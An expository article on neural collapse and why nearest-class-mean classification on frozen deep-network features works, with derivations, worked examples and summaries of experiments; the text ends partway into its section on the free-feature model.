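# Class Means in Deep Networks: Their Geometry and Why Nearest-Class-Mean Classification Works

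## Features, class means and the nearest-class-mean rule

A deep image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, lorry or oak. Just before it produces an answer, the network converts the picture into a vector of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. These vectors are also useful for classes outside the list. For example, suppose we have five labelled photographs of each of several mushroom species that were not in the training data. We can remove the trained network's last layer, run the photographs through the remaining layers, and average the vectors for each species. We then classify another photograph by computing its vector and picking the species with the closest average. Adding the new species this way requires computing only a few averages, with no change to the network's weights.

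This often works very well, and it is not obvious why. Galanti (2026) points out in *Why Pretrained Classifiers Work So Well in Few-Shot Learning* that training involved only the network's own classes. Nothing in that training directly forces two photographs of an unfamiliar species to have features close to each other and far from those of other species.

This procedure is called the nearest-class-mean (NCM) rule, also known as the nearest class-centre, nearest centroid or prototype classifier. Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse*, describe it as the prevailing choice for systems that start from a pretrained network and add classes over time. According to *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026), it often beats more elaborate methods designed specifically for learning from a few examples.

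### A feature map and a linear head

A classifier of this kind has two parts, and Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, set them out in the usual way. All the layers except the last form a feature map, which takes an input $x$ to a vector $h(x)$ of $p$ numbers. These numbers are the features of $x$, the activations of the penultimate layer. The last layer is the linear head. It holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a number $b_c$, the bias, for each class $c$, and it scores the class by

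$$s_c(x) = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c .$$

The network outputs the class with the highest score. Since the scores are linear in the features, the head can only draw flat boundaries in feature space, so the feature map has to arrange the classes so that flat boundaries can separate them. In older systems, engineers fixed the features in advance and trained only the head. In a deep network, both are trained together, so the features can adapt to the head.

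Training starts from $m$ labelled examples of each of $C$ classes, the source classes, and adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss. It turns the scores into probabilities and charges the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class $y$:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{c} e^{s_c}} .$$

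The cross-entropy loss is never zero. Even after the network classifies every training example correctly, training can lower the loss further by increasing the true class's score relative to the others, so the features keep moving. The squared loss instead sums the squared differences between the class scores and their targets, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class, $\sum_c (s_c - \mathbf{1}[c=y])^2$.

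Most training runs add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, which stops the network from lowering the loss just by making its weights larger. Papyan and colleagues set its coefficient to $10^{-4}$ for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and to $5\times10^{-4}$ for their smaller datasets. Features are frozen when the feature map is no longer trained, and any later classifier uses $h(x)$ as a fixed input.

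### Class means and two kinds of variation

The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of the examples in class $c$. The global mean $\mu_G$ is the average feature vector of all examples. When the classes are the same size, it is also the average of the class means. The centred class mean, $\mu_c - \mu_G$, gives the position of the class relative to the dataset as a whole.

Any example's distance from the global mean breaks into two steps, one from the global mean to its class mean and one from there to the example:

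$$h - \mu_G = (\mu_c - \mu_G) + (h - \mu_c).$$

Multiply each side by its own transpose and average over all examples. The cross terms vanish, because the deviations $h-\mu_c$ within a class sum to zero, and the total covariance splits exactly:

$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_B + \Sigma_W .$$

The between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ is the average of $(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top$, and the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ is the average of $(h-\mu_c)(h-\mu_c)^\top$. The within-class spread of a single class is the average of $\|h-\mu_c\|^2$, which measures how loosely the class's features scatter around their mean. Classes are easier to separate when $\Sigma_B$ is large and $\Sigma_W$ is small, at least in the directions that tell them apart.

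### The rule is itself a linear classifier

The NCM rule assigns an input to the class whose mean is closest to its features:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\min_c \|h(x)-\mu_c\|^2 .$$

It looks like a different sort of object from the linear head, since it measures distances and has no trained weights. Expanding the square removes the difference:

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\mu_c^\top h + \|\mu_c\|^2 .$$

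The term $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every class, so it cannot affect which class wins. Drop it and multiply the rest by $-\tfrac12$, which turns the smallest distance into the largest score:

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_c \left(\mu_c^\top h(x) - \tfrac12\|\mu_c\|^2\right).$$

The nearest-class-mean rule is a linear head with weight vector $w_c=\mu_c$ and bias $b_c=-\tfrac12\|\mu_c\|^2$. Some papers double both, which doesn't change the predicted class. The boundary between two classes is the hyperplane halfway between their means, perpendicular to the line that joins them.

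An example with two features can be done by hand. Class A has training features $(4,1)$ and $(4,3)$, so its mean is $(4,2)$. Class B has $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, with mean $(1,0)$. The global mean is $(2.5,1)$, and the covariances are

$$\Sigma_B=\begin{pmatrix}2.25&1.5\\1.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_W=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which add up to the covariance of the four points taken together. Now classify an input with features $(2,1)$. Its squared distance is $4+1=5$ to A's mean and $1+1=2$ to B's mean, so the rule picks B. In the linear form, A's bias is $-\tfrac12(16+4)=-10$ and its score is $8+2-10=0$, while B's bias is $-\tfrac12$ and its score is $2-\tfrac12=1.5$. B wins again, by half the difference in squared distance. The bias matters here: without it A would win by 10 to 2, merely because A's mean is the longer vector.

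Suppose we add a third class, D, with a single labelled example at $(0,4)$. Its mean is that example and its bias is $-8$. An input at $(1,3)$, which the two-class rule assigns to B, now scores 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 4 for D, so it is assigned to D. Adding D doesn't change the weights of A and B. This isn't true of a head trained with cross-entropy, because the loss couples the weights of all the classes.

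Subtracting the global mean from the features and all the class means leaves every distance unchanged, so centring never changes the rule's decisions. If the centred means have equal length, the biases are all equal and the rule picks the class whose centred mean has the largest inner product with the centred feature. Many systems, including those Yi and colleagues study, compare angles instead of distances. When the features and the means have length one, the two comparisons agree, because the squared distance is then two minus twice the cosine of the angle.

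There is a probabilistic reading as well. Suppose that the features of each class follow a normal distribution around the class mean, with the same round shape for every class, and that all classes are equally common. The class with the nearest mean is then the most probable one. If the clouds are long and thin, that no longer holds in general: a point can be close to one mean in ordinary distance and still be a far more typical member of another class. Heads trained on fixed features can correct for this. Papyan and colleagues restate a 1990 result by Webb and Lowe which gives the best head for the squared loss in closed form. Its weight vector for class $c$ is

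$$w_c = \tfrac1C\,\Sigma_T^{\dagger}(\mu_c-\mu_G),$$

where $\Sigma_T^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the total covariance (an inverse that ignores directions with no variation). This head uses the class means too. What it adds to the NCM rule is a rescaling that plays down directions in which the features vary a great deal. Late in the training of an ordinary deep classifier the difference nearly disappears, and the trained head makes almost the same decisions as the NCM rule. That is one of four joint trends which Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse.

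### Few-shot tasks and linear probes

The target classes are the classes that a network must tell apart after training, with its features frozen. A $k$-way $n$-shot task has $k$ target classes and $n$ labelled examples of each. These examples form the support set, and the unlabelled inputs to be classified form the query set. In a 5-way 1-shot task, each class mean is the feature vector of its one labelled example, and random guessing is right 20% of the time on average.

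Accuracy on a single task depends heavily on which classes and examples were drawn, so researchers average over many random tasks. Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, draw 100 tasks of five classes and test on 100 images per class. One of their datasets, Mini-ImageNet, has 600 small images from each of 100 ImageNet classes. Of these classes, 64 are for training, 16 are for validation and 20 appear only in the test tasks. They analyse the corresponding expected error, which averages the error of the NCM rule over random target tasks and random choices of the $n$ examples.

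The main alternative to the NCM rule is a linear probe, a new linear head trained on the frozen features. Researchers often use probes to judge the features, as in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2025), a comparison of pretrained networks on images of dividing cells. As Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026) note in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, the best possible linear rule can do no worse than the NCM rule, which is itself linear. But this holds for the best rule over the whole population of inputs, and a probe fitted to a handful of images may fall far short of it. With 512 features, a 5-way probe has 2,565 parameters, and in the 1-shot case only five images to set them. Countless heads fit those five images perfectly, whereas the class averages completely determine the NCM rule.

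Probes do very well with somewhat more data and good features. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe on frozen features from DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, reaches 83.1% accuracy at 8 shots and 86.2% at 16 on a standard benchmark of 11 datasets.

### Where the rule came from

Classifying by class means is much older than deep learning. R. A. Fisher's linear discriminant analysis of 1936 compares class means after correcting for the within-class covariance, and in text retrieval the plain nearest-centroid rule is called Rocchio classification. In 2013 Mensink, Verbeek and colleagues used class means in *Distance-Based Image Classification* because image collections keep gaining classes, and retraining a classifier each time takes a lot of computation. They tested hand-designed image features on 1,000 ImageNet classes and counted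 an image as an error if its true class was not among the five best guesses. On their smaller, 4,000-dimensional features, the plain rule had 68.0% error, against 38.2% for linear support vector machines (SVMs, trained linear classifiers). A covariance correction similar to Webb and Lowe's cut the error to 43.8%. Learning one linear projection for all classes, chosen to bring images close to their own class mean, cut it to 37.0%.

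The projection carried over to classes it had not been trained on. Mensink and colleagues learned it from 800 classes and tested it on images of the other 200, with all 1,000 classes as possible answers. The error was 40.0%, compared with 36.5% for a projection learned from all 1,000. They then moved to a collection of about 10,000 classes, where they only had to compute new means. With their larger features, this took 48 minutes of processor time, compared with 280 days for the SVMs, but the single best guess was wrong 86.1% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the SVMs. The rule was the same in all these experiments, but its accuracy varied considerably with the space in which it measured distance.

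A deep network can learn that space from raw pixels. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) trained one directly for the NCM rule. Each training step simulated a small few-shot task with the source classes, computed class means from the task's support set, and used negative squared distances to those means as the scores in a cross-entropy loss. On Mini-ImageNet, their network reached 49.4% accuracy in 5-way 1-shot tasks and 68.2% in 5-way 5-shot tasks, while the best earlier methods in their comparison reached 43.6% and 60.6%. An ordinary classification network that gave each test image the label of its nearest labelled example reached only 28.9% and 49.8%, which made special few-shot training look necessary.

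In 2020, Tian and colleagues and Dhillon and colleagues found that simple predictors on top of ordinary pretrained classifiers matched the special-purpose methods. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) start from these two results in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*. Tian and colleagues' plain version, a probe on frozen features, scored 62.0% and 79.6% on the same Mini-ImageNet tasks. Part of that gain over Snell and colleagues comes from a larger network, so the gap overstates the advantage of ordinary training. Still, the network was trained only to separate its 64 source classes.

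## The pattern class means form at the end of training

Ordinary training uses only the source classes, and it leaves their means in a surprisingly regular arrangement. Papyan and colleagues found this by training image classifiers long after they had stopped making mistakes on the training images, and recording the class means, covariances and head throughout. The features of each class clustered more tightly around their mean, and the means spread out towards the same symmetric pattern regardless of what the images showed.

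### 480 networks trained past zero error

Papyan and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets. MNIST has handwritten digits, SVHN has house numbers and FashionMNIST has clothes. CIFAR10 and STL10 have small photographs in 10 classes each, CIFAR100 has small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. They wanted classes of equal size, so they cut MNIST to 5,000 images per class, SVHN to 4,600 and ImageNet to 600. They used three families of convolutional network, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, and chose the depth for each dataset by trial and error. The ResNets ranged from 18 layers on MNIST to 152 on ImageNet.

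They tried 25 learning rates (the size of the training steps) for each pairing of a smaller dataset with an architecture and 10 for each pairing of ImageNet with an architecture, for a total of $6\times3\times25+3\times10=480$ networks. For each of the 21 pairings, they reported on the run with the best test accuracy at the last epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training set).

Papyan and colleagues trained the networks for 350 epochs, or 300 on ImageNet, using the cross-entropy loss and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of images. They did not use data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly cropped or flipped copies, so each network saw exactly the same images in every epoch. The lack of augmentation and the smaller version of ImageNet help to explain why their ImageNet accuracies, between 47% and 65%, are low for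 these architectures.

They studied the terminal phase of training, which begins when the network first classifies all its training images correctly. In practice they set the start at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because several of the datasets contain mislabelled images that can keep a network from reaching 100%. The cross-entropy loss keeps falling after that point. At chosen epochs they ran all the training images through the network and computed the class means $\mu_c$, the global mean $\mu_G$ and the covariances $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$.

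### Four trends and how to measure them

The first trend, NC1, is that the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ goes to zero. Its raw size says little, because doubling every feature quadruples it without changing any decision. Papyan and colleagues therefore measured it against the between-class covariance:

$$\text{NC1}=\frac1C\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The ordinary inverse of $\Sigma_B$ does not exist here. The centred class means add up to zero, so they span at most $C-1$ of the $p$ feature directions, and $\Sigma_B$ has no variation in the rest. The pseudo-inverse ignores those other directions, and so the measure ignores any within-class variation that lies in them. This does no harm to the NCM rule, whose boundaries depend only on the directions that join the means.

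In the earlier two-class example, with means $(4,2)$ and $(1,0)$, NC1 depends only on variance along the line joining the means. The within-class variance along this line is 0.5 and the between-class variance is 3.25, so NC1 is $\tfrac12\times0.5/3.25\approx0.077$.

Under NC2, the centred class means, $\mu_c-\mu_G$, approach equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$. Papyan and colleagues tracked this with three numbers: the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average, which is zero when all the lengths are equal; the standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs of classes; and the average of $|\cos+1/(C-1)|$ over all pairs. They computed the same numbers for the head's weight vectors.

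NC3 says that the head's weight vectors line up with the centred means. Put the centred means side by side as the columns of a matrix $M$, and the weight vectors $w_c$ as the rows of a matrix $W$. The measure is

$$\left\|\frac{W^\top}{\|W\|_F}-\frac{M}{\|M\|_F}\right\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by the norms removes the overall scale. The measure is 0 when the weights are a multiple of the centred means, and 2 when the two matrices have nothing to do with each other.

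Under NC4, the head and the NCM rule choose the same class. To measure this, Papyan and colleagues computed the class means from the training images, then found the proportion of test images for which the head did not choose the class with the nearest mean. This disagreement rate can be zero even when both rules make many errors, as long as they make the same ones.

Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the early literature, defines the measure of agreement between the head and the NCM rule on training images, as a sanity check during training. Agreement is much easier to reach on training images than on test images, because in the terminal phase the head gets almost every training image right and the NCM rule only has to do the same. Kothapalli also traces an early hint of NC4 to 2018, when Cohen and colleagues found that deep classifiers that had memorised their training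 data behaved much like a nearest-neighbour rule.

### The simplex pattern

For three classes the symmetric pattern is easy to draw. Take three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$(1,0),\qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad \left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

With three classes, the centred class means add up to zero, as centred means must, and the cosine between any two of them is $-\tfrac12$, which is $-1/(C-1)$ for $C=3$. With two classes, the means are a pair of opposite points. With four, they are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and the arrows from its centre to any two corners are 109.5 degrees apart.

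There is a recipe for any number of classes. Start with $C$ arrows of length one along the $C$ coordinate axes, subtract their average from each, and stretch the results back to length one. The arrows are then the columns of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{C}{C-1}}\left(I-\tfrac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. Rotating or rescaling all the arrows together still gives a simplex pattern. As the number of classes grows, the angle closes towards a right angle: it is 96.4 degrees for ten classes and 90.06 degrees for a thousand. The pattern takes up $C-1$ dimensions, so a network with 512 features has ample room for 100 classes but not for 1,000.

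No arrangement does better at keeping equal-length vectors apart. Let $u_1,\dots,u_C$ be vectors of length one. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, and multiplying it out gives

$$0\le\Big\|\sum_c u_c\Big\|^2=C+\sum_{c\ne c'}u_c^\top u_{c'} .$$

The last sum has $C(C-1)$ terms, and each of them is the cosine between two of the vectors. It is therefore at least $-C$, and dividing by the number of terms shows that

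$$\text{average cosine}\;\ge\;-\frac{C}{C(C-1)}=-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

Since the largest cosine is at least as big as the average one, the angle between the closest pair is at most the simplex angle. It equals the simplex angle only if every pair has that angle.

Equality in this bound holds whenever the vectors add up to zero. Centred class means always do when the classes are the same size, so if they have equal lengths, their average cosine is exactly $-1/(C-1)$, whatever the individual angles are. For example, take four arrows pointing from the centre of a square to its corners. Each has a cosine of 0 with its two neighbours and $-1$ with the arrow opposite, which averages $-\tfrac13$, the same as for the tetrahedron, but neighbouring arrows are only 90 degrees apart. NC2 adds that the lengths become equal and so do the angles. The maximal angle then follows from the centring.

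The pattern also gives NC1 a plain meaning. If the centred means form an exact simplex pattern, the formula reduces to

$$\text{NC1}=\frac{2s^2}{D^2},$$

where $D$ is the distance between any two class means and $s^2$ is the within-class spread, counted only in the $C-1$ directions that the centred means span. Two centred means of equal-sized classes are always opposite and equally long, so the two-class example qualifies. There $s^2=0.5$ and $D^2=13$, which gives 0.077 again.

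Papyan and colleagues also proved that the simplex pattern is the best possible choice in an idealised version of the classification problem. Imagine a designer who picks one vector for each class, with length at most one. An input is the vector of its class plus random noise, which is normally distributed with the same small variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and a linear rule must guess the class. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the chance of a wrong guess falls roughly like $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$, so the designer wants $\beta$ to be as large as possible. The largest possible value is

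$$\beta=\frac{C}{4(C-1)},$$

and only the simplex pattern and its rotations achieve it.

An input is misclassified when noise carries it more than halfway to another mean, which happens with probability roughly $e^{-D^2/(8\sigma^2)}$, where $D$ is the distance between the two means. In a simplex pattern with vectors of length one, $D^2=2C/(C-1)$, which gives the value of $\beta$ above. When the noise is tiny, almost all errors come from the closest pair of classes, and the simplex pattern puts that pair as far apart as possible. The theorem shows that this pattern is the best choice, but Papyan and colleagues left open how gradient descent finds it.

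### Why tight, symmetric clusters turn the head into the NCM rule

Papyan and colleagues proved that if NC1 and NC2 hold exactly, the best head for those features also satisfies NC3 and NC4. For the squared loss, the proof starts from Webb and Lowe's formula for the best head on fixed features, which has weights $w_c=\tfrac1C\Sigma_T^{\dagger}(\mu_c-\mu_G)$ and biases $b_c=\tfrac1C-w_c^\top\mu_G$.

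By NC1 there is no within-class variation, so the total covariance equals the between-class covariance. This is an average over the classes, and in terms of the matrix $M$ of centred means it reads

$$\Sigma_T=\Sigma_B=\tfrac1C MM^\top .$$

Putting this into Webb and Lowe's formula cancels the two factors of $1/C$ and leaves

$$w_c=(MM^\top)^{\dagger}(\mu_c-\mu_G).$$

Now NC2 comes in. In a simplex pattern the means spread equally in all of the $C-1$ directions that they span. The matrix $MM^\top$ therefore stretches every vector in that space by one and the same factor, which is $r^2C/(C-1)$ if the centred means have length $r$. Its pseudo-inverse shrinks them by the same factor, so

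$$w_c=\alpha(\mu_c-\mu_G),\qquad \alpha=\frac{C-1}{C\,r^2}.$$

Each weight vector is the same multiple of its centred class mean, and this is NC3.

The score of class $c$ is then

$$w_c^\top h+b_c=\tfrac1C+\alpha(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top(h-\mu_G),$$

so the head picks the class whose centred mean has the largest inner product with the centred feature. The NCM rule makes the same choice when the centred means have equal length, because the biases in its linear form are then all equal. NC2 supplies the equal lengths, so the head and the NCM rule agree, and this is NC4.

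We can check this with the three arrows at 120 degrees, where $r=1$, $C=3$ and $\alpha=\tfrac23$. An input at the first class mean gets the score $\tfrac13+\tfrac23=1$ for its own class and $\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0$ for each of the other two. These scores equal the squared loss's targets, so the loss is zero.

The last step depends on the class means having equal lengths. Suppose that three centred means lie on a line at $-3$, $1$ and $2$, so their lengths differ. For an input at $1.2$, the inner products with the means are $-3.6$, $1.2$ and $2.4$, so a head that compares inner products picks the third class. The distances from the means are $4.2$, $0.2$ and $0.8$, so the NCM rule picks the second. The inner-product rule never picks the second class, because it assigns every positive input to the third class and every negative input to the first. The linear form of the NCM rule subtracts half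 the squared length of each mean, which changes the scores to $-8.1$, $0.7$ and $0.4$ and gives the second class the highest score. When the lengths are equal, this correction is the same for all classes, so the head can omit it without changing which class it picks.

The theorem describes the end state, where each class has shrunk to a single point. Real training only approaches this state, and for the squared loss the difference can matter. For example, two classes might have centred means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, each with a within-class variance of $\varepsilon$ in both features and a correlation of $0.9$ between the two features. However small $\varepsilon$ becomes, Webb and Lowe's head points close to the direction $(1,-0.9)$, about 42 degrees away from the line between the means, because it uses the second feature to cancel the noise in the first. It jumps to $(1,0)$ only at $\varepsilon=0$.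 So very tight clusters do not guarantee NC3. Weight decay on the head removes the jump, because it penalizes large weights and cancelling tiny noise brings little benefit. In either case, decisions for inputs near the class means hardly change.

The networks in the experiment used the cross-entropy loss, and for that Papyan and colleagues needed a different starting point. They took it from Soudry and colleagues, who proved in 2018 what gradient descent does to a head on fixed features that a linear rule can separate. As training goes on, the direction of the head approaches that of the max-margin head. This is the head with the smallest weights among those that score every training example's true class at least 1 above every other class:

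$$\min_{w_1,\dots,w_C}\ \sum_c\|w_c\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_c-w_{c'})^\top h\ge1$$

for every example $h$ of class $c$ and every other class $c'$.

Under NC1 all the examples of a class sit at its mean, so there is only one condition for each ordered pair of classes, with the centred mean $\mu_c-\mu_G$ in place of $h$. Add up all these conditions. The centred means sum to zero, so most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

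$$\sum_c w_c^\top(\mu_c-\mu_G)\ \ge\ C-1 .$$

The smallest weights that satisfy this single condition are proportional to the centred means, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. These weights also satisfy each of the original conditions with equality, because all pairs of classes in a simplex pattern have the same geometry. The max-margin head therefore has weights proportional to the centred means, and the NCM rule follows as before. At the end state, moving the training points slightly moves this head's boundaries only slightly.

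### What happened during training

In the 21 reported networks, the lengths of the centred means grew more alike, the cosines between them moved towards $-1/(C-1)$, and the head's weights became more aligned with the means. NC1 kept falling well after the networks had reached zero training error. The head's disagreement with the NCM rule on test images tended to zero. This last finding gives the strongest support for replacing the head with class means, because the networks had not trained on the test images, though these images all came from the source classes.

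Papyan and colleagues also tested whether the extra training helped by comparing test accuracy at the first epoch that reached zero training error with test accuracy at the last epoch. The changes, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.16 | +0.39 | +0.05 |
| FashionMNIST | +0.39 | +0.35 | +0.17 |
| SVHN | +0.71 | +1.06 | +0.06 |
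| CIFAR10 | +0.80 | +0.72 | +0.05 |
| CIFAR100 | +0.82 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
| STL10 | +2.85 | +0.25 | +3.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.86 | −0.96 | −2.66 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 cases, but the median gain was only about 0.35 points and the mean about 0.50. On ImageNet, the largest and hardest of the datasets, ResNet's accuracy fell from 65.41% to 64.45% and DenseNet's from 65.04% to 62.38%. The comparison slightly favours the last epoch, because Papyan and colleagues chose each network's learning rate by its test accuracy at that epoch. Both accuracies also come from the same run, so the effect of the new geometry cannot be separated from the effect of longer training. Researchers disagree about whether tighter clusters help on new data at all.

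Robustness also improved between zero training error and the last epoch. For 100 test images per network, Papyan and colleagues searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the predicted class, and divided its size by the size of the image. The median increase in this ratio was 0.025 and the mean increase was 0.245, so a few networks must have gained far more than the rest.

### How complete the collapse is

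*Topological Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026), a recent replication, trained plain fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units. It used the squared loss for 300 epochs and repeated each run with ten random seeds. NC1 fell from 21.3 before training to 0.034 at the end on CIFAR-10, and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100. On the training images, the head disagreed with the NCM rule about 90% of the time before training and less than 0.1% of the time at the end.

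The symmetric pattern formed less completely. To measure NC2, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto took the matrix of inner products between the centred class means, scaled it to norm one, and computed its distance from the same matrix for an exact simplex pattern. This distance is 0 for a perfect match and at most about 1.41. It fell from 1.01 to 0.19 on CIFAR-10, from 1.27 to 0.19 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.70 to 0.27 on MNIST. At the end the inner products were still off by about a fifth or more of their overall size. The within-class spread shrank by factors of hundreds or thousands, while the departure from symmetry shrank only by factors of about three to seven.

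The same networks were also asymmetric in a way that the class means do not show. By the end of training, between 24% and 56% of the units in the last hidden layer output zero for every training image of a typical class, and most of these units were still active for other classes. When Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto compared the classes by the correlations between units, the distances between classes also stayed very uneven.

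The training method makes a large difference. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, did about 3,900 training runs with two smaller convolutional networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, using the learning-rate schedule of the 2020 experiment. They compared SGD with other optimisers, including Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, and AdamW, which does the same but applies weight decay by shrinking the weights directly instead of adding a penalty to the gradient. Many current systems apply weight decay this way by default.

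The table gives results for a nine-layer ResNet on FashionMNIST. The first three columns of numbers come from runs with the settings of the 2020 experiment, and the last three come from each optimiser's run with the lowest NC3. Here NC3 is the unsquared distance between the scaled matrices. It is 0 when the head is perfectly aligned with the class means and about 1.41 when the two are unrelated.

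| Optimiser | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 | NC1, best run | NC2, best run | NC3, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Adam | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| AdamW | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

AdamW's best run had the tightest clusters and the most symmetric means of the three, but its head remained clearly misaligned with the means. Its NC3 of 0.49 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88 between the head's weight matrix and the matrix of centred means, compared with 0.99 for the best SGD run. Zhao and colleagues confirmed the misalignment with a simpler check. The centred means add up to zero, so weight vectors proportional to them must also add up to zero. With AdamW, the sum of the weight vectors grew during training. Running AdamW for 2,000 epochs instead of 200 barely changed its NC3. A 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet gave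 the same contrast between Adam and AdamW.

They qualify the original account in two ways. The four trends need not appear together, and in real runs each measure levels off at a small value above zero, so there is no sharp test of whether a network has collapsed. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe collapse as stronger or weaker, comparing each measure with its value before training and the lowest value that any run reached.

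NC4 behaved differently from the rest. The head and the NCM rule agreed whenever training accuracy came close to 100%, whether or not the other three measures had become small. The formula for NC1 suggests why. Suppose that the means form a simplex pattern and that each cluster is round within the directions they span. Then the boundary between two classes lies

$$\sqrt{\frac{C-1}{2\,\text{NC1}}}$$

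standard deviations from each class mean. With ten classes and an NC1 of 0.05, as in the SGD run, that is 9.5 standard deviations. With AdamW's much looser 0.20 it is still 4.7, so hardly any training example comes near a boundary. Both rules then label almost every training example correctly, and they must agree on it. Clusters in real networks are not exactly round, and test images lie further out than training images. Even so, the calculation shows that the NCM rule can match the head well before the geometry is anywhere near perfect.

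Transformers also collapse when the task is small. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that a small vision transformer trained on MNIST reached 98.8% test accuracy and an NC2 of about 0.05, but its NC1 levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021 and did not fall below 0.01 in 800 epochs. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, trained ResNets and transformers with between 2 and 34 blocks of layers on digits, small photographs and film reviews, for 5,000 epochs each. They found that the collapse became more complete as the networks got deeper.

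The pattern is weaker for larger tasks and ordinary training lengths. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 in a 50-layer ResNet on two image datasets and in the language model BERT on two text classification datasets, and found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps. On ImageNet, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, found that the within-class spread remains substantial and differs between classes. Networks tend to make more errors on the classes with the widest spread. A 50-layer ResNet classified every image of its best class correctly, but only 16% of the images of its worst. This is far from the equal treatment of classes that the simplex pattern implies, even though ImageNet's classes are roughly balanced. Networks trained on very uneven classes,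 and language models, depart from the pattern in other ways.

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, measured how far standard cross-entropy training falls short of the simplex pattern. They used the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the class means spread over and equals $C-1$ for an exact simplex pattern. An 18-layer ResNet reached 8.6 out of 9 when trained on CIFAR-10 and 57.1 out of 99 when trained on CIFAR-100. When they scaled the features and the weight vectors to length one during training, and compared each class's weight vector with all the images in a batch, the effective rank rose to 9.0 on CIFAR-10 and 99.0 on CIFAR-100. Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 72.1% to 72.9%, or to 73.6% with a further change to the loss.

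They also used the class means as a classifier in networks trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. They assigned each input to the class whose mean was closest in angle. This was as accurate as a linear probe on CIFAR-10 (95.0%), CIFAR-100 (73.9%) and ImageNet (75.1%), and more accurate on a 100-class subset of ImageNet (86.8% against 84.8%), though the probe used features from an earlier layer. The class means matched the probe on CIFAR-100 even though they were far from the simplex pattern, with an effective rank of only 66.7 out of 99.

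## Why training pulls features to their class means and spreads the means apart

The loss contains no term for class means, clusters or angles, so the collapse that Papyan and colleagues observed must come from the ordinary loss, weight decay, and a large network's freedom to move its features. Theorists explained it by treating the feature vectors themselves as the quantities that training adjusts, ignoring the layers that compute them. In this simplified setting, the best possible solution has tight classes with means in a simplex pattern, and the proof takes a few lines. It is harder to show that real networks behave the same way.

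### The free-feature model

A large enough network can fit almost any labelling of its training images, which suggests that it can put each image's features almost anywhere. The free-feature model takes this literally. Let $h_{c,i}$ be the features of the $i$-th example of class $c$. We choose these vectors directly, together with the head, to minimise

$$\frac{1}{Cm}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell_{\text{CE}}(Wh_{c,i}+b,\,c)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\sum_c\|w_c\|^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{c,i}\|h_{c,i}\|^2 .$$

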